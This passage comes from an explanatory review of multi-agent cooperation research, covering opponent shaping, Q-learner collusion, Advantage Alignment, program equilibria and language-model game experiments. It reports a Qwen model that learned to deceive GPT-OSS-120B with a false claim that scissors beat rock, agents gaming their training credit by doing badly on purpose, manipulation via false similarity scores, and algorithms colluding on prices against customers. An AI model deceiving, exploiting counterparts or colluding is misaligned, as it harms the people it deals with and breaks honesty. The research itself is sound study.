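| After B defected | −0.75 | 3.5 × (−4) × 0.1 = −1.40 | −2.15 |

A naive learner would lower both probabilities equally. The LOLA learner becomes more likely to cooperate after B cooperates and less likely to after B defects, which moves it towards tit for tat. It still gives no weight to B's payoff. It reciprocates because this teaches B to cooperate, which is worth 3.5 points to A. If B's learning step were below about 0.07, the first total would be negative, and A would cooperate less in both situations.

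Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an iterated game with payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and ran the training 50 times. Pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 points a round, almost exactly the 1 point for mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged 1.94 and mostly played tit for tat. They also had the two kinds of learner play each other. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B is naive | B uses LOLA |
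|---|---|---|
| A is naive | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| A uses LOLA | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Of these two learning rules, LOLA earns a player more whichever one the other player uses, and both players earn most when both use it, so the choice between the rules is not a prisoner's dilemma. A more elaborate learner that assumed its opponent was using LOLA earned only 1.83 against a LOLA learner, so it gained nothing from that assumption.

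LOLA needs the other agent's internal parameters, or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, a grid world where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had the exact parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA learners each wrongly assume that the other is naive. It calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent using a broader search could exploit a LOLA learner.

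### Q-learners that find cooperation unaided

Naive learners sometimes reach cooperation without any such term. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can move from always defect to win-stay lose-shift. The learner remembers only the last round and plays against itself, using one table of estimates for both players.

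The proof requires "optimistic" starting estimates, which are high for some untested moves. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 10 points, permanent mutual cooperation 30, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, about 19.5. The starting estimate must then be between 10 and 19.5 for cooperating after mutual defection, and between 19.5 and 30 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. Learning then passes through three phases.

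1. Both players defect in every round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value of 10, until it drops below the untested estimate for cooperating. They then cooperate.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 19.5, until it too drops below the estimate for cooperating.
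3. They now keep cooperating. This brings 3 points in every round, so the estimate rises towards 30 and they have no reason to switch back.

This argument depends on self-play. Both players use the same table, so they switch to cooperation in the same round and each earn 3 points on their first attempt. A learner with its own table that switched alone would earn 0, and its estimate of the value of cooperating would fall.

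The learners must also take small steps and experiment rarely. No simulated run reached cooperation when the players went against their current estimates in a fifth of their moves. If the learners experiment at all, the proof guarantees only a high probability that they will reach either win-stay lose-shift or the alternating strategy, which cooperates in half the rounds.

The proof also depends on the payoffs. Win-stay lose-shift punishes a defection with only one round of mutual defection, so it deters defection only if the discount factor exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is 1/2 for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but it is 1 for the standard payoffs. Since the discount factor is below 1, the proof does not cover the standard game.

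Two separate learners can also find win-stay lose-shift, but less reliably. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, trained pairs of agents from random starting estimates, using a close relative of Q-learning. In one game, with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0.6, at most 40% to 50% of starting points led to win-stay lose-shift in an idealised, noise-free version of the learning process. With the ordinary noise of learning from a limited number of rounds, the share rose to more than 80%. The researchers suggest that noise dislodges the other stable strategies more easily than it dislodges win-stay lose-shift.

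These results required agents that gave heavy weight to later rounds, with discount factors of about 0.98 or 0.99. Learning took around a million rounds, or 100,000 if the agents updated their estimates in large batches. The strategy of always defecting was stable at every setting.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners and people play the same games. The 12 games combined three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. For people, the discount factor was the chance of another round. People cooperated more than algorithms with the usual settings in all 12 games, and significantly more in eight. When the reward and the discount factor were both low, some people still cooperated, but the algorithms never did. Algorithms that experimented more cooperated more than people only when the reward and the discount factor were both very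 high.

The people in these experiments mostly used tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect. The algorithms used tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected, which is the alternating strategy in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. That last strategy disappeared when the algorithms changed partners within larger groups, and grim trigger became common. Self-interested learners may therefore follow different rules from people for when to punish and forgive, even where they cooperate about as often.

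### When cooperation harms a third party

Much of the interest in cooperating Q-learners comes from economists who study price-fixing, where sellers' cooperation costs their customers money. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers often learned to keep prices high. Kasberger and colleagues explain that if one seller undercut the other, a temporary price war followed, in which average prices dropped and then gradually rose again.

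Bertrand and colleagues also cite a study of a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing tools based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the tools. Regulators therefore have reason to want learning algorithms that fail to cooperate, and a method that helps self-interested agents escape mutual defection could also help sellers collude.

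### Language models trained on their own reward

Unlike Q-learners, which start with no knowledge of the game, language models have already been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness and cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether this background keeps the models cooperative when they train on their own payoffs.

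The models were small open ones from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Each model played ten-round matches against itself for the standard payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma. After each batch of matches, training made moves more likely if they had led to higher discounted payoffs than those in comparable matches.

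Every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted down to it. Short-sighted training, the likely cause in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, cannot explain this. This training used a discount factor of 0.9 for later rounds, which is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium if the players don't know when the match will end. The matches had a fixed length, but the researchers found no difference when they made it random.

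The models also learned to play greedily in two other games. In one, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each knows how much the other values them. The models learned to claim everything, including items the other player valued more.

The other game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then both state how many coins they want. If they claim more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. Players would average 50 points each per round if they were honest and always gave the coins to the one with the winning hand, but they average 27.5 if both claim everything. The models learned to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins.

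### How Advantage Alignment works

To counter this drift, Piche and colleagues adapted a method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. LOLA's calculations become far too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Advantage Alignment has a similar effect but changes only how much credit the training gives to each move:

credit for A's move = A's advantage + β × γ × B's advantage × A's past advantages

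- **A's advantage** is how much more A earns from this round onwards than it would normally expect from the same position. Naive training uses this term alone.
- **B's advantage** is the same quantity for B, so it is positive if the round turned out well for B.
- **A's past advantages** are the sum of A's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting more. The last round has weight γ, the one before it γ², and so on.
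- **γ** is the discount factor.
- **β** sets the strength of the added term. If it is 0, the agent is a naive learner.

The sign of the added term depends on how B has been treating A.

| | The move helps B | The move hurts B |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rounds went well for A | A learns to make it more often | A learns to make it less often |
| Recent rounds went badly for A | A learns to make it less often | A learns to make it more often |

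For example, suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and A's advantage was 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before. The discounted sum of these advantages is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. A now cooperates, which has an advantage of −1 for A and 3 for B. The credit is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2.61, or about 2.5, so A becomes more likely to cooperate in that situation. If the earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the credit would be about −4.5, and A would become less likely to cooperate.

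In this example, training counts a point for B as worth about 1.2 points to A after good rounds and −1.2 after bad ones, whereas an agent with a fixed concern for others would have a single weight. A's weights come from its own interest, since Duque and colleagues derived the formula from the goal of maximising A's return against an opponent that is also learning to maximise its own. They also proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it can affect which equilibrium the players reach but doesn't push them away from one they are already playing.

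The method requires information about B's rewards during training, but not afterwards. This information is easy to get when one team trains both agents, but two rival companies would have to share or estimate it.

### What the method achieved

Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on a Qwen model with about seven billion parameters. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the model averaged 2.96 points a round against itself with Advantage Alignment's added term and 1.0 without it, over three training runs each. The trained model played much like tit for tat, cooperating with a program that always cooperated and defecting after a first-round loss against one that always defected. It would have scored more by defecting against the program that always cooperated, so it did not find the highest-scoring reply to every opponent.

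In this game a designer could get similar behaviour without training, since an untrained model largely played tit for tat when instructed to. The same kind of instruction did not produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games, where what counts as cooperating is less obvious.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents trained in three ways.

| Training | Against its own kind | Against agents trained on their own reward | What those opponents earned |
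|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the joint reward produced almost perfect cooperation but left the agents open to exploitation. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less from cooperation but were much better protected. They were still somewhat unfair to the agents trained on the joint reward, earning 44.9 points while those agents earned 37.1.

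The training was also unstable, and the paper gives the failure rate as two runs in eight. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs stayed at or returned to the payoff for mutual defection, while in the prisoner's dilemma one run was unstable. The failing models gradually lost the ability to write answers in the required format. The agents also became greedy if β was too small. If it was too large, they could increase their credit by doing badly on purpose, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

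The researchers then tested whether a learner could exploit other models. They trained a Qwen model on its own reward in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-120B did not learn during the experiment and ran at its lowest reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to take a growing share of the points. One of its tactics was to claim, when it held scissors against rock, that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the learner exploited its opponent in a similar way.

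Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the same kind of learner learned to cooperate, because cooperating gave it a higher payoff. A machine trained only on its own payoff can therefore learn either to deceive or to cooperate, depending on which works better against its opponent. The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B doesn't show how a model would have done if it had reasoned for longer or could learn from being cheated.

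Opponent shaping can produce unfair results too. Piche and colleagues mention ShapeLLM, a 2025 method that language-model agents used to steer other learners into outcomes where the agents could exploit them.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got self-interested learners to cooperate by changing the opponents they faced, without adding a special term or giving the learners access to the other player's rewards.

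Their agents were small neural networks that could remember the whole match. They played 100-round matches with payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −1. In half of its matches, an agent faced another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a fixed program that chose its moves using five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced. Each agent trained only on its own payoff, and the agents converged on cooperating with each other.

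The researchers tested their explanation one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to work out within a match how its opponent behaved and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, meaning that it pushed the other into cooperating while keeping more than an equal share of the gains. Extortion worked because the frozen agent adjusted its play to whatever paid best.
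3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate within the match, training then reinforced the cooperative behaviour, and both became more cooperative over time.

Unlike two players with fixed extortion strategies, these agents could escape mutual defection because each was still adapting. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues had described the same mechanism in 2025, but with separate groups of fast and slow learners. In the new experiment, every agent adapted quickly within a match and slowly through training.

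The self-interested agents cooperated only when they trained against a varied pool and didn't know which opponent they were facing. When the researchers removed the random programs, so that the agents trained only against each other, the agents fell into mutual defection. The same thing happened when the pool stayed varied but each agent knew from the start who its opponent was. An agent with that information doesn't need to work out its opponent's behaviour during the match, so it doesn't develop the adaptability that would let an opponent pressure it.

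Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard form of naive learning, and the other had the agent predict how the match would continue and favour moves with higher predicted payoffs. Both led to cooperation in the main experiment. But when two extortionate agents trained against each other with the standard method, some pairs moved towards cooperation and then returned to mutual defection. The comparison without the pool is also easier to interpret for the standard method, because the researchers also changed the data used to prepare the agents when they tested the predictive method.

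### Larger models and richer games

Weis and colleagues suggest that their result should also hold for large language models, which already adapt to what they read and were trained on very varied material. They did not test any language models, and no other researchers seem to have published a replication yet.

The experiments by Piche and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Their models could also adapt to the history of a match, but still learned to defect when trained on their own reward. These models had trained only against themselves, and Weis and colleagues' agents also defected under that condition, so the two results are compatible. But in a further test, Piche and colleagues left out the Advantage Alignment term and had the model play against both its current and earlier versions. It still ended with 1.0 point a round. Past copies of one model vary much less than random programs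 do, so the obvious next experiment is to train a language model against a pool of opponents like the one Weis and colleagues used.

The drift towards defection when models are trained on their own reward is the better supported finding. It appeared in three families of language model and three games, and Tennant and colleagues saw it in a smaller model. But all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the Q-learning results show that agents maximising their own payoffs do not always end up defecting. The evidence that Advantage Alignment works on language models comes only from the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model with seven billion parameters, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo 3, which might have helped.

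Researchers have also studied games with more than two players. Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which agents harvest a shared, exhaustible resource, and got better results than earlier methods had. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to any number of players by adding a term for each other player. Shaping, like retaliation, is probably harder in large groups, because one agent's conduct has little effect on what each of the others learns.

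The choice of reward still matters in games that involve more discussion. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained language models on games such as Avalon, in which players with hidden roles discuss and vote. The models became better at inferring other players' roles and predicting their decisions. When the reward explicitly included their effect on other players' votes, they also learned to change those votes.

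## Letting the players read each other's code or face a copy

A one-shot game has no later round in which to reward or punish, so retaliation and opponent shaping can't support cooperation. But programs may have reasons to cooperate that human strangers lack. A program can read another's code before moving, and it may meet an exact copy of itself.

### An equilibrium between programs

Suppose A and B each write a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then moves for its author. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither author could earn more by submitting a different one.

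Two programs that always defect form such a pair. A short program makes cooperation an equilibrium too:

1. Compare the other program's code with this program's own code.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both authors submit it, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Even if both authors are entirely self-interested, defection no longer dominates, because B's choice of program now affects A's move.

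According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein later presented it too, as did Moshe Tennenholtz in the 2004 paper "Program equilibrium".

This program's weakness is that it cooperates only if the other program's text is identical. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), Oesterheld notes that one programmer might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Either change makes both programs defect, although both programmers intended the same behaviour.

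Programmers who can talk beforehand could agree to use identical code, but this is hard for programs that do more than play one game. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 left to spend. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000 units, but if both clean their own streets, each gets only 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The funds' programs would probably never match, because each contains code for its own causes.

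### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would look at what the other program does rather than how it is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied one called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

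Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X.

Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose there is a proof of X. Then there is also a proof that A's program cooperates, and a proof that B's does.
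2. A's program is searching for a proof that B's cooperates, so it finds one and cooperates. B's program does the same.
3. So if there is a proof of X, X is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X.
5. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

The same argument does not lead to mutual defection, because FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate. If two programs instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated unless they found one, the same five steps would make both defect.

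FairBot as described could search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses this by extending Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. Two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

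Two FairBots can cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages or somewhat different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. It would therefore suit a self-interested author better than FairBot if some opponents always cooperate.

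Proofs are practical only if the other program is simple enough to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, points out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also run the other program to see what it does, then copy its move. But if both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a small change:

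1. With a small probability ε, such as 1%, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of stopping at step 1. The chain of simulations therefore stops with probability 1, after 100 runs on average, and the chance that it lasts for more than 1,000 runs is below one in 20,000. The last program in the chain always cooperates outright. The program that simulated it copies that move, as does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate.

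Neither author can gain by switching to a program that always defects. It would get 5 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04 instead of 3. Defecting only some of the time doesn't raise the average either, as long as ε is no more than 1/3. If ε were 1/2, an opponent that cooperated at random half the time would average 3.125.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, because it "starts" by cooperating and then copies what the other player did in the "last round". The earlier rounds are simulations, so the program can use a strategy from the iterated game in a game that is played only once.

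In the 2022 paper, Oesterheld showed that this simulating program also cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates with PrudentBot too, if PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's 1% chance of cooperating with a defector. Programs written using different methods can therefore still cooperate with each other. The program that cooperates only with exact copies defects against all of these, and they defect against it, except that the simulating program cooperates outright 1% of the time.

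A hundred nested simulations take almost no time for a short program, but would take a lot of computing power for a large language model. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that the theory assumes the programs have rational authors, and doesn't explain how a program could work out for itself that it should play this way.

### Dispositions that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar proposal about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser always picks the move that gives it the higher payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because constrained maximisers can cooperate with each other.

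In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson turned the idea into programs. These moral players did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the prisoner's dilemma. Danielson also went further than Gauthier by letting players communicate, test one another's principles and copy them.

The usual objection is that a disposition to cooperate benefits a player only if others can see it. Suppose half the players are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, it has probability q of mistaking it for another constrained maximiser and being exploited.

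- A constrained maximiser averages 1 + p − q/2.
- A straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 2q.

Constrained players do better than unconstrained ones only if p is more than 2.5 times q. If players cannot tell the types apart at all, p equals q and constrained players always do worse. If they never make mistakes, q is 0 and constrained players do better whenever p is above 0. The fewer players are constrained, the higher this ratio must be, and if only a tenth are, p must be more than 6.5 times q.

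A self-interested player would do better still by seeming constrained and then defecting. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which programs could read each other's code, and many simply searched it for particular words. The winner, as Oesterheld remembered it, contained such words and defected anyway. FairBot is harder to fool because it relies on what the code does, but even this safeguard requires assurance that the code it reads is the code that will play.

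Most machines will not have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program the opponent has submitted, instead of the code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread.

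A single number measuring how much two agents differ may be enough for them to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each agent see only this number. An agent can then follow a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is small", and an agent that switches to a defecting rule increases the difference and so loses the other's cooperation. They proved that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code, and found that simple machine-learning methods could learn to cooperate. Earlier experiments with reinforcement learners that could see each other fully had failed to reach cooperative equilibria, according to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025).

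### The argument from similarity

In all of these cases, one program's move depends on the other program's code. Another argument for cooperation requires only that the two players think alike, not that they can read each other's code.

Anatol Rapoport, who later entered tit for tat in Axelrod's tournament, argued in the 1960s that two rational players in the same position should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's version, in which the two must reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. If A defects, B will too and each gets 1, whereas if A cooperates, B will too and each gets 3, so A should cooperate. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and argued that knowing the other player is similarly capable is enough to justify cooperating.

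That last claim is doubtful for people, who rarely know how alike they are, but more plausible for software. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that different people may use copies or near-copies of the same program to act for them.

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis connected the argument to Newcomb's problem, in which you get a closed box and can also take a visible $1,000. The box contains $1 million only if a good predictor expected you to leave the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 makes you $1,000 richer whatever the box contains, but people who take it usually find the box empty.

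The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the other player in place of the predictor. Each player can take 1 point or leave it, and receives another 3 points only if the other player leaves theirs. Lewis observed that one way to predict what people will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch, and another prisoner who thinks as you do is such a replica. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed that the two problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis.

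### How similar the other player must be

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the move that would be the best news about its payoff. Suppose A thinks that, whichever move it makes, B will make the same one with probability s.

- If A cooperates, it expects 3s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s.
- If A defects, it expects 1s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s.

Cooperating is better if 7s is more than 5, so the chance of a match must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. In general, the threshold is (T − S)/(R − S + T − P), which falls to 2/3 if T is 4. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to be right only slightly more than half the time, because the million is so much more than the thousand.

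A record of matching moves does not establish this chance. Suppose two unrelated programs, A and B, each defect at random 95% of the time. Their moves match in about 90% of games, well above 5/7. But B cooperates 5% of the time whatever A does, so A's move is no evidence about B's and A should defect. A's best move depends on how much more likely B is to cooperate when A does. If B cooperates with probability x when A cooperates and y when A defects, cooperating is better for A if 3x is more than 1 + 4y.

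### The causal reply

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges a move only by what it causes. A's move cannot change B's, even if B is an exact copy and A's cooperation would be good evidence that B cooperates. The dominance argument therefore still applies, whatever the value of s.

An evidential reasoner can answer that agents like itself earn 3 against their copies, while causal reasoners earn 1. The causal reasoner can accept those figures and still deny that it made a mistake, because its copy was always going to defect. It never had the chance to earn 3, and cooperating would have earned it 0.

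Both sides agree about the payoffs and about how likely the moves are to match, but they disagree about whether a player has a reason to cooperate because cooperating is evidence that the other player will too. No experiment can settle that, and philosophers have argued about it since Robert Nozick drew attention to the conflict in 1969.

A developer who installs the same program on both sides causes both moves, so even under causal decision theory, the developer should make the program cooperate with its copies. The dispute over decision theory matters again when the program must reason for itself, or when rival owners each control one of two similar programs.

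Training can push a machine towards causal or evidential reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a finding that one common type of Q-learner behaves more like a causal reasoner. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent therefore treats its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, as evidential decision theory recommends.

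### Language models that read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand each other's strategies when written as code. They took 239 programs from the open-source library that Harper and colleagues used. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that move at random were harder to predict.

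The researchers then had a Chinese model, Kimi K2, write programs to play ten-round matches for the standard payoffs. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. There were ten matches in all, and after each one the model saw the opponent's program and wrote a new one of its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing of three instructions: to maximise the score, to maximise it cooperatively, or to maximise it using deception where useful.

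The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The model moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and don't need to read its code. Programs with deceptive instructions tried hardest to exploit others but did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulated population, both the cooperative and the deceptive instructions could become established.

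Since the matches lasted ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity can explain this cooperation, and the results provide little evidence about whether models would find a program equilibrium in a one-shot game. A further test has the same limitation. Two instances of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the prompt specified this kind of program and included tit for tat as a suggested fallback.

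### Language models told how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the one-shot game. They gave each model a figure for its similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

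| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and becomes complete between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, with a slow rise |

The models' written reasoning often mentioned their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. Their cooperation therefore seems to come largely from self-interest combined with evidential reasoning, although written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and relied on the dominance argument.

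Many of the models treated the score, s, as the probability of a matching move, but they usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect whatever they did. With the standard payoffs, this assumption lowers the threshold for cooperating from s = 5/7 to s = 1/3, because cooperating then earns 3s and defecting always earns 1.

The models were much less careful about where the score came from. When told that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek and Gemma, generally treated it as meaningless. Even then, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Someone could therefore exploit several of these models by giving them a false or irrelevant score.

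Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests. With scores based on moral or personality questions, the models mostly cooperated and achieved about 72% of the best possible joint result, by the paper's measure. With scores based on a very hard knowledge test, on which their answers differed more, the models defected almost every time. Neither kind of test measures how closely the models' moves match in a prisoner's dilemma.

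Newer models may be more open to this reasoning. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

### Language models told that they face themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models who their opponent was instead of giving them a score. The models played a 20-round public goods game in pairs. In each round, a player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a fund, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Players got back only 0.8 of each point they put in, but if both gave everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

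The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to favour the common good, told it to favour its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. Each combination ran for 100 games.

When both players had selfish instructions, all four models gave about 2 to 3.3 points more a round if they believed they were playing themselves, as the argument from similarity would predict. But when both had instructions to favour the common good, all four gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less with the same belief, which the argument does not explain.

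The effect also depended on the wording. In a second study, the researchers rephrased the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was or asking for reasoning before each move. Most differences shrank to less than a point, and with selfish instructions on both sides, Llama 4 and Qwen3 now gave slightly less when told they were playing themselves.

In a third study, four real copies of each model played together. Being told this led Sonnet 4 to give up to about 2.5 points more under the common-good instruction, but hardly changed what it gave under the selfish one. Under the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Because all these games were repeated, the models may also have been adjusting their expectations about retaliation.

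*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that some models could use the knowledge that they faced copies to coordinate when both players needed to make the same move, but not when they needed to make different moves. Two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, and they have no basis for deciding which one should choose differently. Larger models were no better at this, and the ability did not carry over reliably from pairs to larger groups.

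A shared model name is also weak evidence that two players will reach the same decision, which is what the argument requires. In a 2026 study cited by Kundu and colleagues, Za, Panos and Cuheln separated whether the players were the same model from whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did. They found that cooperation depended on that expectation, not on whether the models were the same.

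## Testing how language models play

Researchers can only find out what a language model maximises by describing a game, recording its moves and inferring an objective from them. Small changes to the description can change the result. Long and Teplica, for example, found that most of the differences they had observed shrank when they reworded the instructions. A good test therefore has to rule out the wording and the set-up as explanations for what looks like a motive.

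### A procedure in seven steps

1. State the objective. If a prompt gives payoffs but no goal, the model has to supply one, and a researcher may mistake that guess for a fixed preference. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave no goal and told their models that "preferable strategies" were uncertain. That is a reasonable way to find a model's default, but only a second run with a stated goal shows whether the model can pursue its own payoff when asked to.
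2. Hide the game's name. A model that reads the words "prisoner's dilemma" may repeat what textbooks recommend without looking at the payoffs. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, described the game as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one. The disguise was only partly effective, because some models still wrote that they would play tit for tat.
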